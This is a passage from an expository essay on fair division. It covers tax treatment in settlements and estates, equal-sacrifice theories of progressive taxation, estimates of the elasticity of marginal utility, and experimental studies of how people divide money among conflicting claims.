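- An older agreement moves to the new treatment only if the couple change it and the change expressly says so.
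- Child support is never deductible and never counts as income.

California kept the old treatment for its own income tax until recently, but it now follows the federal rule for agreements made after 31 December 2025, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Tax News November 2025* (2025). Alimony from a 2022 divorce there can therefore be free of federal tax but subject to state tax. Anyone comparing two settlements has to check their dates, because $10,000 a month is a pre-tax amount in an agreement from 2018 and an after-tax amount in one from 2026.

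### Reading an entitlement as gross or net

Who bears the tax depends first on how the entitlement is worded. "Sixty per cent of the account" or "half of the residue" means a share of the asset itself, so Anna gets 60 per cent of the account and pays her own tax. "Free of tax", "equal after tax" or "enough to give her €3,000 a month to live on" means an amount left after tax, so the payment has to be grossed up to cover the tax. Judge Jarman quotes a legal textbook that recommends a clause saying which is intended, because silence leads to lawsuits.

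If the document doesn't specify whether the shares apply before or after tax, the purpose of the payment may decide it. Maintenance is meant to cover living costs, which people pay out of net income, so the after-tax amounts matter. Dividends and profit shares are divided according to ownership, regardless of each owner's tax bracket.

Where neither the words nor the purpose helps, I would divide the money before tax. The split then doesn't depend on anybody's private affairs, it meets both weighted proportionality and weighted envy-freeness at any flat rates, and it matches what English courts do when a will doesn't address the question. Anna and Ben can still agree on something else that leaves both better off.

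This default is for people who receive parts of the same asset. If they receive different assets, ignoring the tax can leave them with unequal amounts. In Russo's example, Simon wants to treat his two children equally. Paul will get Simon's home, which is free of capital gains tax, and Art will get an investment property, which isn't. Suppose each is worth €400,000, selling Art's would cost €50,000 in tax, and there is €100,000 in cash to divide. If the executor ignores the tax, each child gets €50,000 of the cash and Paul is €50,000 ahead. If the executor deducts it, Paul gets €25,000 of the cash and Art €75,000, and both have €425,000. Russo considers neither method correct in itself and advises asking Simon. If nobody asked him and Art means to sell soon, deducting the tax is closer to treating the children equally. If Art will live in the property for thirty years, most of the €50,000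 is hypothetical.

Heirs who can't agree on a future tax bill can avoid estimating it by giving each person their entitled fraction of every asset. Each then gets the same fraction of the value and of the tax that comes with it. This works for accounts and shares but not for indivisible assets such as houses. *How to Settle an Estate*, an article in the journal *Management Science*, looks for ways to divide such assets between two people so that the split is fair by several measures at once, including market value and the "tax base", the figure from which the tax office calculates the gain.

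People who choose a net split should write down which tax rates to use and the date they are taken from. Anna and Ben could use their rates on the day of the aunt's death, 40 and 20 per cent, so that a pay rise for Anna the following year doesn't reduce what Ben gets.

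## Sharing a tax bill among people with unequal incomes

So far tax has reduced what people keep of their shares, but a tax bill can also be what people have to divide. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara earn €60,000, €40,000 and €20,000 a year and must pay €24,000 in tax between them. Their incomes are the claims c_i. The amount E is their total income after tax, €96,000, and the share x_i is what each person keeps. The claims add up to €120,000, which is more than E, so this is the same problem as dividing an estate that can't cover its debts.

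### Flat, head and levelling taxes

Each of the main rules for sharing a shortage is then a familiar kind of tax. Under the proportional rule, everybody keeps the same fraction of their income, here 80 per cent, which is a flat tax. Under the equal-losses rule, everybody pays the same sum, which is a head tax. Under the equal-awards rule, which economists call a levelling tax, everybody keeps the same sum, here €38,000, unless they earn less. Clara earns less, so she pays nothing.

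| Tax | Anna (earns €60,000) | Ben (earns €40,000) | Clara (earns €20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax | €12,000 (20%) | €8,000 (20%) | €4,000 (20%) |
| Head tax | €8,000 (13%) | €8,000 (20%) | €8,000 (40%) |
| Levelling tax | €22,000 (37%) | €2,000 (5%) | €0 (0%) |

A tax is progressive if the share of income it takes never falls as income rises, and regressive if that share never rises, so a flat tax is both. Moulin points out that the levelling tax and the head tax are the two extremes among taxes under which a person who earns more than another pays at least as much tax and has at least as much left after tax.

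The Talmud rule gives the same result as the head tax here, €8,000 each. With a larger bill the two differ. As long as the bill is no more than half of total income, the Talmud rule never takes more than half of anyone's income, whereas a head tax can take all of Clara's.

A head tax makes sense as a fee for a service worth the same to everybody, and a levelling tax makes sense if the goal is to make incomes as equal as possible. A flat tax needs a separate defence. The argument from splitting and merging is weak for income tax, as de Frutos concedes.

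### Equal sacrifice

In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill wrote that equality of taxation "means equality of sacrifice". Each person should feel the loss from paying tax as much as everybody else does. If y is a person's income, t the tax on it and u(y) the value of an income of y, Mill's principle says that

u(y) − u(y − t) = k

where k is the same for everybody. (We write u instead of v because some of the functions below have no finite value at zero. Only differences in value matter here.)

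If u is the logarithm, the equation becomes ln(y/(y − t)) = k, so y − t = e^(−k) y. Everyone keeps the same fraction of their income, so the tax is flat.

Suppose that u(y) = −1/y. This function also rises with income, but it flattens out faster than the logarithm. The equation is 1/(y − t) − 1/y = k, which gives y − t = y/(1 + ky). With incomes in thousands of euros, the three people keep 96 in total when k is about 0.0055. Anna keeps 45.2, Ben 32.8 and Clara 18.0, so they pay about 14.8, 7.2 and 2.0.

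The result can go the other way. With the square root, each extra euro is still worth less than the one before, but equal sacrifice takes a larger share of Clara's income than of Anna's.

| Value function u(y) | Elasticity | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √y | 0.5 | €10,100 (17%) | €8,200 (20%) | €5,700 (28%) |
| ln y | 1 | €12,000 (20%) | €8,000 (20%) | €4,000 (20%) |
| −1/√y | 1.5 | €13,600 (23%) | €7,600 (19%) | €2,800 (14%) |
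| −1/y | 2 | €14,800 (25%) | €7,200 (18%) | €2,000 (10%) |

The elasticity of marginal value, ε = −y u″(y)/u′(y), is the percentage by which the value of one more euro falls when income rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 1, a euro is worth half as much to somebody with twice the income, so that person has to pay twice the tax to feel the same loss. If ε is 0.5, a euro is worth about 71 per cent as much, and paying twice the tax is too large a loss. If ε is 2, a euro is worth a quarter as much, and paying twice the tax is too small a loss.

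This works for other functions as well:

1. Let x = y − t be what a person keeps. Differentiating u(y) − u(x) = k with respect to income gives u′(y) = u′(x)(1 − t′), where t′ is the tax on the next euro. So 1 − t′ = u′(y)/u′(x).
2. Tax takes a growing share of income when the next euro bears more tax than the average one, which means that 1 − t′ is smaller than x/y.
3. Putting the two together, y u′(y) must be smaller than x u′(x). Since x is smaller than y, this is true at every income if z u′(z) falls as z rises.
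4. The slope of z u′(z) is u′(z) + z u″(z), or u′(z)(1 − ε), which is negative when ε is greater than 1.

So the value of extra money has to fall by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income, not just be lower for the rich. Mill himself favoured a flat rate on income above the minimum needed to live on. With a minimum of €10,000, that rate would be 26.7 per cent, and Anna, Ben and Clara would pay about €13,300, €8,000 and €2,700.

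### Equal percentages and equal last euros

"Equal sacrifice" can also mean that everybody gives up the same percentage of value, rather than the same amount. *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle* (Young, 1986) traces this distinction to the Dutch writer A. J. Cohen Stuart in 1889. Under the percentage meaning, u(y − t) = (1 − r)u(y), with the same r for everybody.

If value is the square root of income, taking an equal amount of value from everyone produces a regressive tax, while taking an equal percentage produces a flat one. A person who gives up a fraction r of their value keeps a fraction (1 − r)² of their income, so under a 20 per cent tax each of the three gives up 10.6 per cent of their value. Equal percentages also produce a flat tax when value is any other positive power of income.

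Cohen Stuart preferred that everyone give up an equal percentage of the value of their income, and measured the value of an income y as u(y) = ln(y/m), where m is a subsistence income. If m is €10,000, all three people give up about 15.3 per cent of this value and pay €14,400, €7,600 and €2,000. Petersen (2011), in *Income Taxation and the Choice of the Tax Rate Schedule*, calls the result "delayed progression", in which tax rates rise with income but more and more slowly.

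This tax depends heavily on the zero point of u, the scale of value. Adding a constant to u doesn't change the amount of value each person gives up, but it does change the percentage. Young objects that Cohen Stuart's scheme needs a precise definition of subsistence and makes the tax negative for anyone below that level. Under this scheme, people's tax rates also change if all incomes double and the subsistence level m stays the same.

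The economist Francis Edgeworth set out another version in 1897, in which the last euro of tax should hurt everybody equally. If it hurt Clara more than Anna, the government could reduce the total sacrifice by moving that euro of tax from Clara to Anna. Equal marginal sacrifice therefore means the smallest total sacrifice or, as *Equal sacrifice taxation* (Stovall, 2019) puts it, the largest total value of what people keep. If all three have the same concave function, this rule gives the levelling tax, for the same reason that heirs who maximise their total value end up with equal shares.

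Edgeworth recognised this consequence but stopped short of recommending it, partly because of its effect on work. If the government takes everything above €38,000, Anna has no financial reason to earn €60,000. All these rules assume that incomes stay the same whatever the tax, an assumption that becomes less believable as the top rate rises.

### Which taxes amount to equal sacrifice

One could accept Mill's principle and still not know what u looks like. Young's *Distributive Justice in Taxation* (1988) approaches the problem from the other side. It starts with properties that a method of sharing taxes should have, none of which mentions value:

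- The method is consistent, so Anna and Ben split their part of the bill in the same way whatever Clara earns.
- If the total bill rises, everybody pays more.
- If the government needs more money later, it can work out the extra tax from what people have left and get the same result as if it had raised the whole sum at once.
- Tax doesn't change the order of incomes.

Young proved that any continuous method with these properties is an equal-sacrifice tax for some function u.

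The third property excludes the Talmud rule, because under that rule raising the tax in two stages can change what each person pays in total, as with the estate that arrived in two payments.

The proof constructs u from the tax method itself. If the method takes Ben from €40,000 to €37,000 whenever it takes Anna from €60,000 to €55,000, we can call those two losses equal. Because the method can raise tax in stages, we can also add successive losses together, which gives us the scale u. The theorem supports Mill less than it seems to, because u describes the method and may not match what anybody feels. Supporters of a flat tax, for example, can always say that it equalises sacrifice measured by the logarithm of income.

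Stovall shows that the second property follows from the others, and extends the result in two ways. Young's family of tax rules leaves out the head tax, because an equal share can be more than somebody's whole income. If the bill were €72,000, each person would owe €24,000, but Clara has only €20,000. Stovall's family lets somebody who can't cover an equal share sacrifice less than the others.

The second extension drops the requirement that people with equal incomes pay equal tax. The only effect is that each person can have their own function u_i. American tax bills, for example, depend on the number of dependants. Suppose Ben supports two children, and the government counts each percentage loss of his income as twice as serious as the same loss for Anna or Clara. With logarithmic functions, Ben then pays 12.6 per cent of his income and the other two pay 23.7 per cent. Stovall shows that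 these functions need a common unit, though not a common zero, so the government can't equalise losses without deciding how a loss to Ben compares with one to Anna, as the factor of two does here.

Requiring that a tax work in the same way at every scale narrows the choice much further. If all incomes and the total bill double, everybody's tax should double as well. In his earlier paper, Young proved that the only equal-sacrifice taxes that meet this condition and are never regressive are the flat tax and the family

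t = y − y/(1 + ky^p)^(1/p)

where p is greater than zero and the elasticity is 1 + p. Setting p = 1 gives the tax for u(y) = −1/y. As Moulin notes, the tax approaches a flat tax as p goes to zero and a levelling tax as p grows without limit. The argument about how progressive a tax should be then becomes an argument about one number.

### Estimating the elasticity

One way to find that number is to assume that a country already taxes people according to equal sacrifice, and work backwards. If ε is constant, the first step of the proof above says that 1 − t′ equals (x/y)^ε, so

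ε = ln(1 − marginal rate)/ln(1 − average rate)

If someone pays 20 per cent of their income in tax and 30 per cent on the next euro, the tax implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

Young's 1986 paper reports values of p between 0.65 and 0.75 for the United States and West Germany, which means elasticities of 1.65 to 1.75. In *Progressive Taxation and Equal Sacrifice*, Young (1990) tested American tax schedules from 1957 to 1987, when the top rate fell from 91 to 38.5 per cent. Equal sacrifice explained the distribution of the tax quite well in most years, but not under the schedule that followed the 1986 reform, perhaps because Congress cared a lot about having fewer tax brackets.

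A good fit doesn't show that legislators were aiming for equal sacrifice. Young estimated both the elasticity and the level of sacrifice from the tax schedules themselves, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can closely match many progressive schedules.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied the formula to British incomes in the 2000s and found an elasticity of 1.5. This estimate weights each income band by its number of taxpayers and includes national insurance contributions. Without the weighting, it is 1.3. For a worker on the average production wage, the estimate averaged 1.45 between 1948 and 2007.

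Using these figures to defend progressive taxes would be circular, since they assume that existing taxes are fair. Groom and Maddison therefore also used methods that have nothing to do with tax:

- **Saving.** People whose extra money quickly loses value prefer steady spending, so they respond less to changes in interest rates. This gave 1.6 for Britain.
- **Demand for food.** How purchases respond to income and to prices reveals the elasticity, provided that the benefit of food doesn't depend on what else people buy.
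- **Insurance.** People pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large one, and the size of the premium indicates how steeply value falls.
- **Happiness surveys.** Researchers compare how satisfied people at different incomes say they are with their lives.

Pooling the results gave an elasticity of 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 1. A much larger set of 158 American and British studies, most of them about saving, gives a similar average of 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.05. But *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK* finds a value close to 1 when it infers the elasticity from government policies, including modified tax-based estimates.

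Governments use the same number to evaluate projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets it at 1.0 when calculating how much less a benefit to a richer future generation counts. The guidance also lists 1.3, from a study of happiness surveys, and Groom and Maddison's 1.5 as plausible values. The US Office of Management and Budget chose 1.4 in its 2023 guidance, which allowed agencies to give more weight to costs and benefits for poorer people. Hammitt's *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (2026) reports that the government revoked that guidance in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which doesn't endorse such weights.

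Hammitt doubts that any of these methods measures the elasticity objectively. Choices show which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Somebody who insures her house may value extra money nearly as much as the money she has but hate risk, just as Clara might refuse a lottery with a higher average value. Estimates from happiness surveys depend on the assumption that a step from 5 to 6 means the same as one from 8 to 9, and the same for everybody. Tax schedules also reflect how legislators expect people to respond, and perhaps a concern for the poor that goes beyond the value of money to them. HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* adds that citizens' preferences and a judgement about what is best for society may give different values for the elasticity.

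A flat tax imposes equal sacrifice only if the elasticity is exactly 1 at every income. The Treasury uses that figure, but it is at or below the low end of most estimates. If the elasticity is 1.5, Anna should pay about 23 per cent and Clara 14 per cent, so anyone who accepts Mill's principle in its simplest form has fairly good reason to favour moderately progressive rates. Hammitt's criticism weakens this case but does not help the flat tax, because if nobody can measure the elasticity, there is no reason to think it is 1 either.

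*Redistribution with Needs* (2024) gives a different argument for a single rate, without using value functions. It requires that equal people pay equal taxes, that small changes in circumstances don't cause jumps in tax, and that people pay the same total whether the government assesses two periods separately or together. Only a linear income tax, with one rate on every extra euro, meets all three conditions. Such a tax may include a payment to each person, so it can still redistribute.

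There is some reason to accept the last condition. Under the tax for u(y) = −1/y, with k unchanged, Ben pays about €14,400 over two years if he earns €40,000 in each. If he earns the whole €80,000 in one year, he pays about €24,400. But a government can remove this difference and keep progressive rates by taxing people on their average income over several years.

### Is income before tax an entitlement?

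Every rule in this section treats the incomes of €60,000, €40,000 and €20,000 as claims. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel deny that people are entitled to their income before tax. Anna's salary depends on courts that enforce contracts, a currency, roads, schools, and laws about companies and trade unions, which governments pay for with taxes. Without taxes, she would have no €60,000 salary to be entitled to. On this view, income before tax is a figure in a calculation and has no moral standing of its own.

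On this view, we should ask whether the whole system of property, taxes and public spending treats people justly, not whether 12, 8 and 4 is a fairer split than 8, 8 and 8. Any tax that belongs to a just system is fair. Murphy and Nagel think equal sacrifice makes sense only for libertarians, who believe people have a moral right to what the market pays them.

In bankruptcy, a bank's loan is valid before the court divides the assets, and the division doesn't change what the bank lent. But a tax law is one of the rules that determine what people own. So if an entitlement is something settled before the division starts, income before tax is a doubtful example.

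Defenders of private property have two replies. The first, in the tradition of John Locke, is that people own their labour before any state exists, so a state that protects Anna's earnings doesn't create her right to them. Anyone who makes this reply has to say how much her labour would earn without the state, and hardly anybody thinks it would be €60,000.

The other reply is that Anna has no right to keep the whole €60,000 but still has some claim based on what she earned. If she worked longer hours than Ben to earn more, a tax that left them with the same income would give her nothing for the extra hours. This seems right, and Murphy and Nagel can accept it, since a just system may well reward effort. But such a claim doesn't have to be proportional to earnings. Someone who earns three times as much as Clara because of a rare talent or a lucky choice of career hasn't necessarily made three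 times the effort.

### The flat tax as a fair share of what the state adds

In *Power and Market*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objects that sacrifice theories treat government only as a burden and leave out the benefits it is supposed to supply. Other writers have tried to use those benefits to justify the flat tax.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *Takings* (1985) that a state may take people's property only if it gives them something worth more in return, and that people should share the resulting surplus in proportion to what they hold. He thought this supported a flat tax. The philosopher David Gauthier concluded in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people would divide the gains from cooperating so that the largest relative concession is as small as possible. A person's relative concession is the fraction they give up of the most they could hope to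 gain.

Barbara Fried, a law professor, criticised the attempt to derive the flat tax in this way in her article *Proportionate Taxation as a Fair Division of the Social Surplus* (2003). The difficulty is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara would each earn €10,000 without a state. With one, they earn €120,000 in total and keep €96,000 after tax, so the state adds €66,000 to the €30,000 they would have had. They could divide that surplus in proportion to several things:

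| Divide the €66,000 in proportion to | Anna's tax | Ben's tax | Clara's tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income without the state | €28,000 | €8,000 | receives €12,000 |
| Income with the state, before tax | €17,000 | €8,000 | receives €1,000 |
| The rise in income before tax | €13,300 | €8,000 | €2,700 |
| A flat tax, for comparison | €12,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 |

In the first row, each of them gains €22,000 and ends up with €32,000, so a principle meant to protect private holdings leads to complete equality. Gauthier's principle gives the same result if each of them could hope for the whole surplus, because equal relative concessions then mean equal gains. The third row matches Mill's flat rate with a minimum of €10,000. The flat tax divides the surplus proportionally only if people's incomes without a state would be in the same 3 to 2 to 1 ratio as their actual incomes, and nobody knows whether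 they would be. A comparison with ordinary markets doesn't justify the flat tax either, because shops usually charge rich and poor customers the same price, which is closer to a head tax.

Epstein also gives a more practical defence in *Can Anyone Beat the Flat Tax?* (2002). Since nobody can measure what each person gains from the state, a government that tries to tailor taxes to those gains gives every interest group something to fight over. With a single rate, a majority can't raise taxes on a minority without paying the higher rate itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same point in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960).

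This is a better argument for the flat tax than the one from the surplus, since it doesn't depend on knowing what people's incomes would have been without a state. But its aim is to limit the power of majorities, and a flat tax does that only in part. A majority can still vote to spend the money on itself, and interest groups can still win exemptions and deductions even when there is only one rate. Other fixed formulas would also constrain legislators. If a constitution set p at 0.5 in Young's formula and let parliament choose only k, a majority that wanted to raise more from Anna would also have to raise its own taxes, and the tax would still be progressive.

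## What people judge fair when entitlements differ

Heirs may reject a rule even when the executor has a good argument for it. Since the late 1970s, researchers have studied which rules people prefer. Some use questionnaires that ask people how they would divide something between strangers. Others run laboratory experiments in which people divide real money as arbitrators or as claimants. Most participants have been students.

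### The same fruit as a need and as a taste

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, neither of whom had a prior claim to the fruit. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. In another, they differ in taste. Jones will pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The numbers are the same in both versions, so any rule based only on value functions must give the same division in both.

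The respondents didn't. Each of them saw only one version and chose from a list of splits:

| Grapefruit for Jones and Smith | Avocados for Jones and Smith | Need (163 people) | Taste (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 and 6 | 0 and 12 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 and 4 | 0 and 12 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 and 3 | 0 and 12 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 | 2% | 35% |

The split that 82 per cent chose gives each man 800 milligrams of the vitamin. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20 in both versions. When the men needed the fruit for the vitamin, 82 per cent of a new group again gave both men equal amounts of the vitamin, although this cut Jones's grapefruit from eight to four. When the men wanted the fruit for its taste, only 6 per cent chose that split, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. Most people therefore compensated Smith for a poor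 metabolism but not for caring less about fruit, which is close to the distinction Dworkin drew between disabilities and tastes.

Respondents were willing to compensate Smith only up to a point. In a third version of the vitamin question, Smith's body gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, and Jones has to give up all but two grapefruit for both men to get the same amount of the vitamin. Only 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose that division, and 27 per cent gave each man six grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

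The answers about taste are harder to interpret, because we can't tell whether the 35 per cent who gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados cared about total satisfaction or about equal resources. That division produces the largest total value, but it also gives each man 12 pieces of fruit, and it is where they would end up if each started with half of everything and they traded at market prices.

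Even when both people have needs, the benefits each could get don't fully determine which division people judge fair. In another question, put to 110 people, Smith needs vitamin G, which only the avocados contain. Jones needs vitamin F, which only the grapefruit contain, but his body also uses half a milligram of vitamin G for each milligram of F. The two men can reach the same combinations of benefits as in the first vitamin question, yet only 37 per cent now chose equal benefits, and 38 per cent gave Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. A likely reason is that the unequal option gives each man six avocados, which both need. If so, people care about how the goods are divided as well as about the benefits.

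In one question, Jacob leaves $1,000 to his two sons and asks a friend to divide it. Reuben is convinced that the estate is worth $1,200 and Simeon that it is worth $800, and the brothers don't speak to each other. The friend can give them $500 each, or give Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each believes he has received half. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent chose the equal split and 48 per cent chose the $600 and $400 split.

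Most of the people who answered the fruit questions were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer at the end of their entrance exam. The exam setting may have led them to look for a correct answer, and the answer sheet made one easy to find because it listed how much of the vitamin each man would get. However, economists in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the first vitamin question. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that they have no evidence people would divide real goods in the same way.

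### Outsiders judging claims that can't all be met

Jones and Smith had equal rights to the fruit, but Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, looked at people whose entitlements differ. In their questionnaire, two people have always divided a budget of 2,490 according to performance, but the budget has now fallen to 2,050. In one version the better performer used to get 1,640 and the other 850, and in a second version the amounts were 1,980 and 510. Students in Vienna said how a neutral arbitrator should divide the smaller budget, and other students there bargained over the same sums for real money. The table shows the better performer's share of the 2,050.

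| | Claims of 1,640 and 850 | Claims of 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Equal awards | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Proportional rule | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Equal losses | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Average judgment of outsiders | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Average agreement between bargainers | 57.3% | 58.5% |

The outsiders' average is almost exactly proportional when the claims are less unequal, but it is four points lower and matches equal awards when they are more unequal. Averages can mislead, since a few people who want an equal split pull the figure down. Of the four rules, the proportional rule was closest to 18 of the 30 individual answers in the first version and 14 of the 29 in the second.

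Support for the proportional rule was stronger when Gächter and Riedl explained the four rules to another group and asked them to rank the rules. Among respondents who saw the less unequal claims, 27 of 31 ranked it first, as did 19 of the 29 who saw the more unequal ones. The equal split came last on average in both groups. These respondents were choosing a fixed rule for a budget that would change often, and they had to imagine not yet knowing whether they were the better performer.

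The reason for the claims also affects what people judge fair. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, gave 164 students in Alicante and Málaga six stories. In each, three parties have claims of 49, 46 and 5, but there is only 20 to divide. The equal-awards rule gives them 7.5, 7.5 and 5, the proportional rule gives 9.8, 9.2 and 1, and the equal-losses rule gives 11.5, 8.5 and 0.

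| Who has the claims | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors of a bankrupt bank | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Creditors of somebody who has died | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Shareholders of a bankrupt bank | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Sons whose father promised them money | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Taxpayers, with their incomes as claims | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Charities that the bank had agreed to support | 46% | 12% | 42% |

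The proportional rule has the most support in every story, but its lead ranges from 4 to 83 percentage points. The aunt's second will is most like the story of the three sons, in which more than a third of respondents preferred to pay the smallest claim in full and split the rest equally. Herrero and colleagues suggest that this preference may reflect Spanish custom, under which a large part of an estate goes to the children in equal shares.

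In the tax story, the 20 is the tax bill and the "losses" are what people keep, so the equal-losses rule is a levelling tax that leaves everyone with the same amount as far as possible. A third of respondents chose it, and just over half chose a flat tax. In the story about charities, the bank had promised more to those with greater social relevance, and almost as many respondents favoured the large claims as chose proportional shares. Herrero and colleagues connect this result with a health care questionnaire by Cuadras-Morató, Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán, in which respondents slightly preferred equal losses. The result also fits Moulin's view that equal losses suits patients short of insulin.

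A weakness of this questionnaire is that respondents could choose only among three rules. The very small third claim also makes the choice stark, since its holder gets all of it, a fifth of it or none of it, depending on the rule.

Bosmans and Schokkaert gave Belgian and German students nine problems of this type in *Equality preference in the claims problem* (2009). In one version, the claimants own a firm and contribute to it to different degrees, and in the other, they are pensioners who paid different contributions during their careers. In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (2015), Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues list this study among the questionnaire studies in which respondents found the proportional rule the most attractive.

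### Estimating how many people hold each view

Cappelen and colleagues replaced the hypothetical stories with real work and money. At a Norwegian business school, 109 students spent 31 short rounds on tasks such as adding numbers or counting black squares. In each round they worked for one of five "firms" and earned a claim of 15 kroner on it if they met the target. The computer then made some firms bankrupt, leaving 35, 50 or 65 per cent of the money owed. Nearly all the students arbitrated four cases, each between two other participants, with no stake in the outcome and no law to follow. Their decisions determined what those participants were paid.

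Suppose two workers have claims of 60 and 140 kroner, and 100 kroner is left. The person with the smaller claim gets 30 under the proportional rule, 50 under equal awards and 10 under equal losses. An arbitrator who gives that person 35 doesn't follow any of the rules exactly, so Cappelen and colleagues had to allow for errors. They assumed that every arbitrator has one of the three rules in mind and that larger departures from it are less likely. The probability of giving the amount y is proportional to

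exp(−γ(y − m)²/2E)

where m is what the arbitrator's rule would give, E is the money left, and γ measures how closely the arbitrator keeps to the rule. If γ is 1, somebody who believes in proportional division gives 35 almost as often as 30 (88 per cent as often). Somebody who believes in equal awards gives 35 about a third as often as 50, and somebody who believes in equal losses gives it only 4 per cent as often as 10. Multiplying these probabilities over a person's decisions shows how well each rule explains that person's behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues let γ vary between people, and looked for the population shares that made all the observed decisions most likely.

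An estimated 85.4 per cent of the arbitrators followed the proportional rule (standard error 5.6 points), 11.5 per cent followed equal losses (4.9 points) and 3.1 per cent followed equal awards (2.6 points), so the share for equal awards could well be zero. Leaving the proportional rule out of the model makes the fit much worse, while leaving out either of the others hardly changes it.

Individual decisions often departed from the proportional rule. On average, the person with the smaller claim held 29.6 per cent of the claims and received 33.1 per cent of the money. But that person got nothing in 16 per cent of the decisions, exactly half in 22 per cent and everything in 3.5 per cent. In 15 per cent of the decisions, the arbitrator paid somebody more than their claim, or paid more to the person with the smaller claim. The model treats these cases as errors, although some arbitrators said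 they felt sympathy for the person who was owed less. It also has no category for people who would split the money equally whatever the claims. The estimate of 85 per cent therefore means the proportional rule describes most arbitrators better than the other two rules do, not that 85 per cent of them divided the money in exact proportion.

Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, together with Astri Drange Hole, had estimated shares of this kind in 2007, in an experiment on what they called the pluralism of fairness ideals. The amount each player produced depended partly on how much they chose to invest and partly on a rate of return that the experimenters assigned. One player then divided the joint product with another. The researchers distinguished three ideals, none of which fitted everyone. Strict egalitarians think both players should get the same, and libertarians think each should get what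 he or she produced. Liberal egalitarians reward the choice to invest but not the luck of a high rate of return. Because the players were dividing money between themselves and someone else, the researchers also had to estimate how much weight each person gave to fairness compared with their own gain.

The two experiments disagree less than it seems. Players in the 2007 experiment had to decide what justified unequal shares. In the bankruptcy experiment, every claim came from the same kind of work at the same pay, so the answer was fairly obvious. *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989) reports a similar pattern in a questionnaire about production. Respondents accepted effort as the main justification for different incomes but disagreed strongly about rewarding innate ability. Heirs and business partners may therefore find it easier to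 agree on a rule once nobody disputes the weights.

### What claimants accept when the money is their own

Gächter and Riedl's bargainers earned their claims in a general knowledge quiz. The budget then usually shrank, and the two had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide 2,050 points. If they failed, neither got anything. In a comparison group without a quiz or claims, every pair that reached an agreement split the money equally. Claims shifted the division toward the quiz winners, who averaged 57 or 58 per cent. But that was less than half of the way from an equal split to a proportional one when the claims were less unequal, and less than a third of the way when they were more unequal.

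Gächter and Riedl conclude that the agreements come closest to equal awards, which is right for claims of 1,640 and 850 but not for claims of 1,980 and 510. With the second pair of claims, 15 of the 22 agreements were closer to an equal split than to any other rule, whereas equal awards would have given the winner 75 per cent.

One explanation is that both players lost the same amount if the talks failed, so the player with the smaller claim had as much power to refuse a deal as the other. Gächter and Riedl add that people tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them. Nine of the 40 pairs never agreed and got nothing. In an earlier experiment, Gächter and Riedl (2005, *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*) found that claims people can no longer collect still influence their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reach a deal.

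The laboratory study by Herrero and colleagues seems to contradict this. In it, 300 students in Alicante played in groups of three, with the same claims of 49, 46 and 5 on a total of 20. In some of the games, one player could impose the rule that suited them best, and at least 96 per cent of those rounds ended with that rule, whichever rule it was. In the last game, nobody had that power, and each player named one of the three rules. Players who named the same rule as somebody else received the amount that rule gave them. A player whose rule nobody else named got nothing and paid a small fine.

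When the game came with a story about a bankrupt bank, all three players named the proportional rule in 55 per cent of the first ten rounds and in 89 per cent of the last ten. Without a story, the figures were 28 and 66 per cent. Groups almost never agreed on either of the other rules.

Herrero and colleagues chose the claims so that each player would have a different favourite rule. The proportional rule was best for the middle claimant and second best for the other two, which made it a natural compromise and helped it win. Other claims can remove this advantage. If Clara, Ben and Anna claim €100, €200 and €300 from €200, Ben gets €66.67 under both the proportional rule and equal awards. He could then side with Clara, who does best under equal awards, without losing anything.

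The two laboratory studies also differed in the power they gave people. In Vienna, each person could veto any split and propose any figure. In Alicante, two people could reach an agreement without the third, and they had only three rules to choose from and twenty rounds to learn what the others would do. An executor who needs every heir's signature should probably expect the heirs to settle somewhere between equal and proportional shares, especially if one entitlement is much larger than the others. If an arbitrator or a majority decides, a proportional split is more likely.

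### Is agreement about fairness evidence of fairness?

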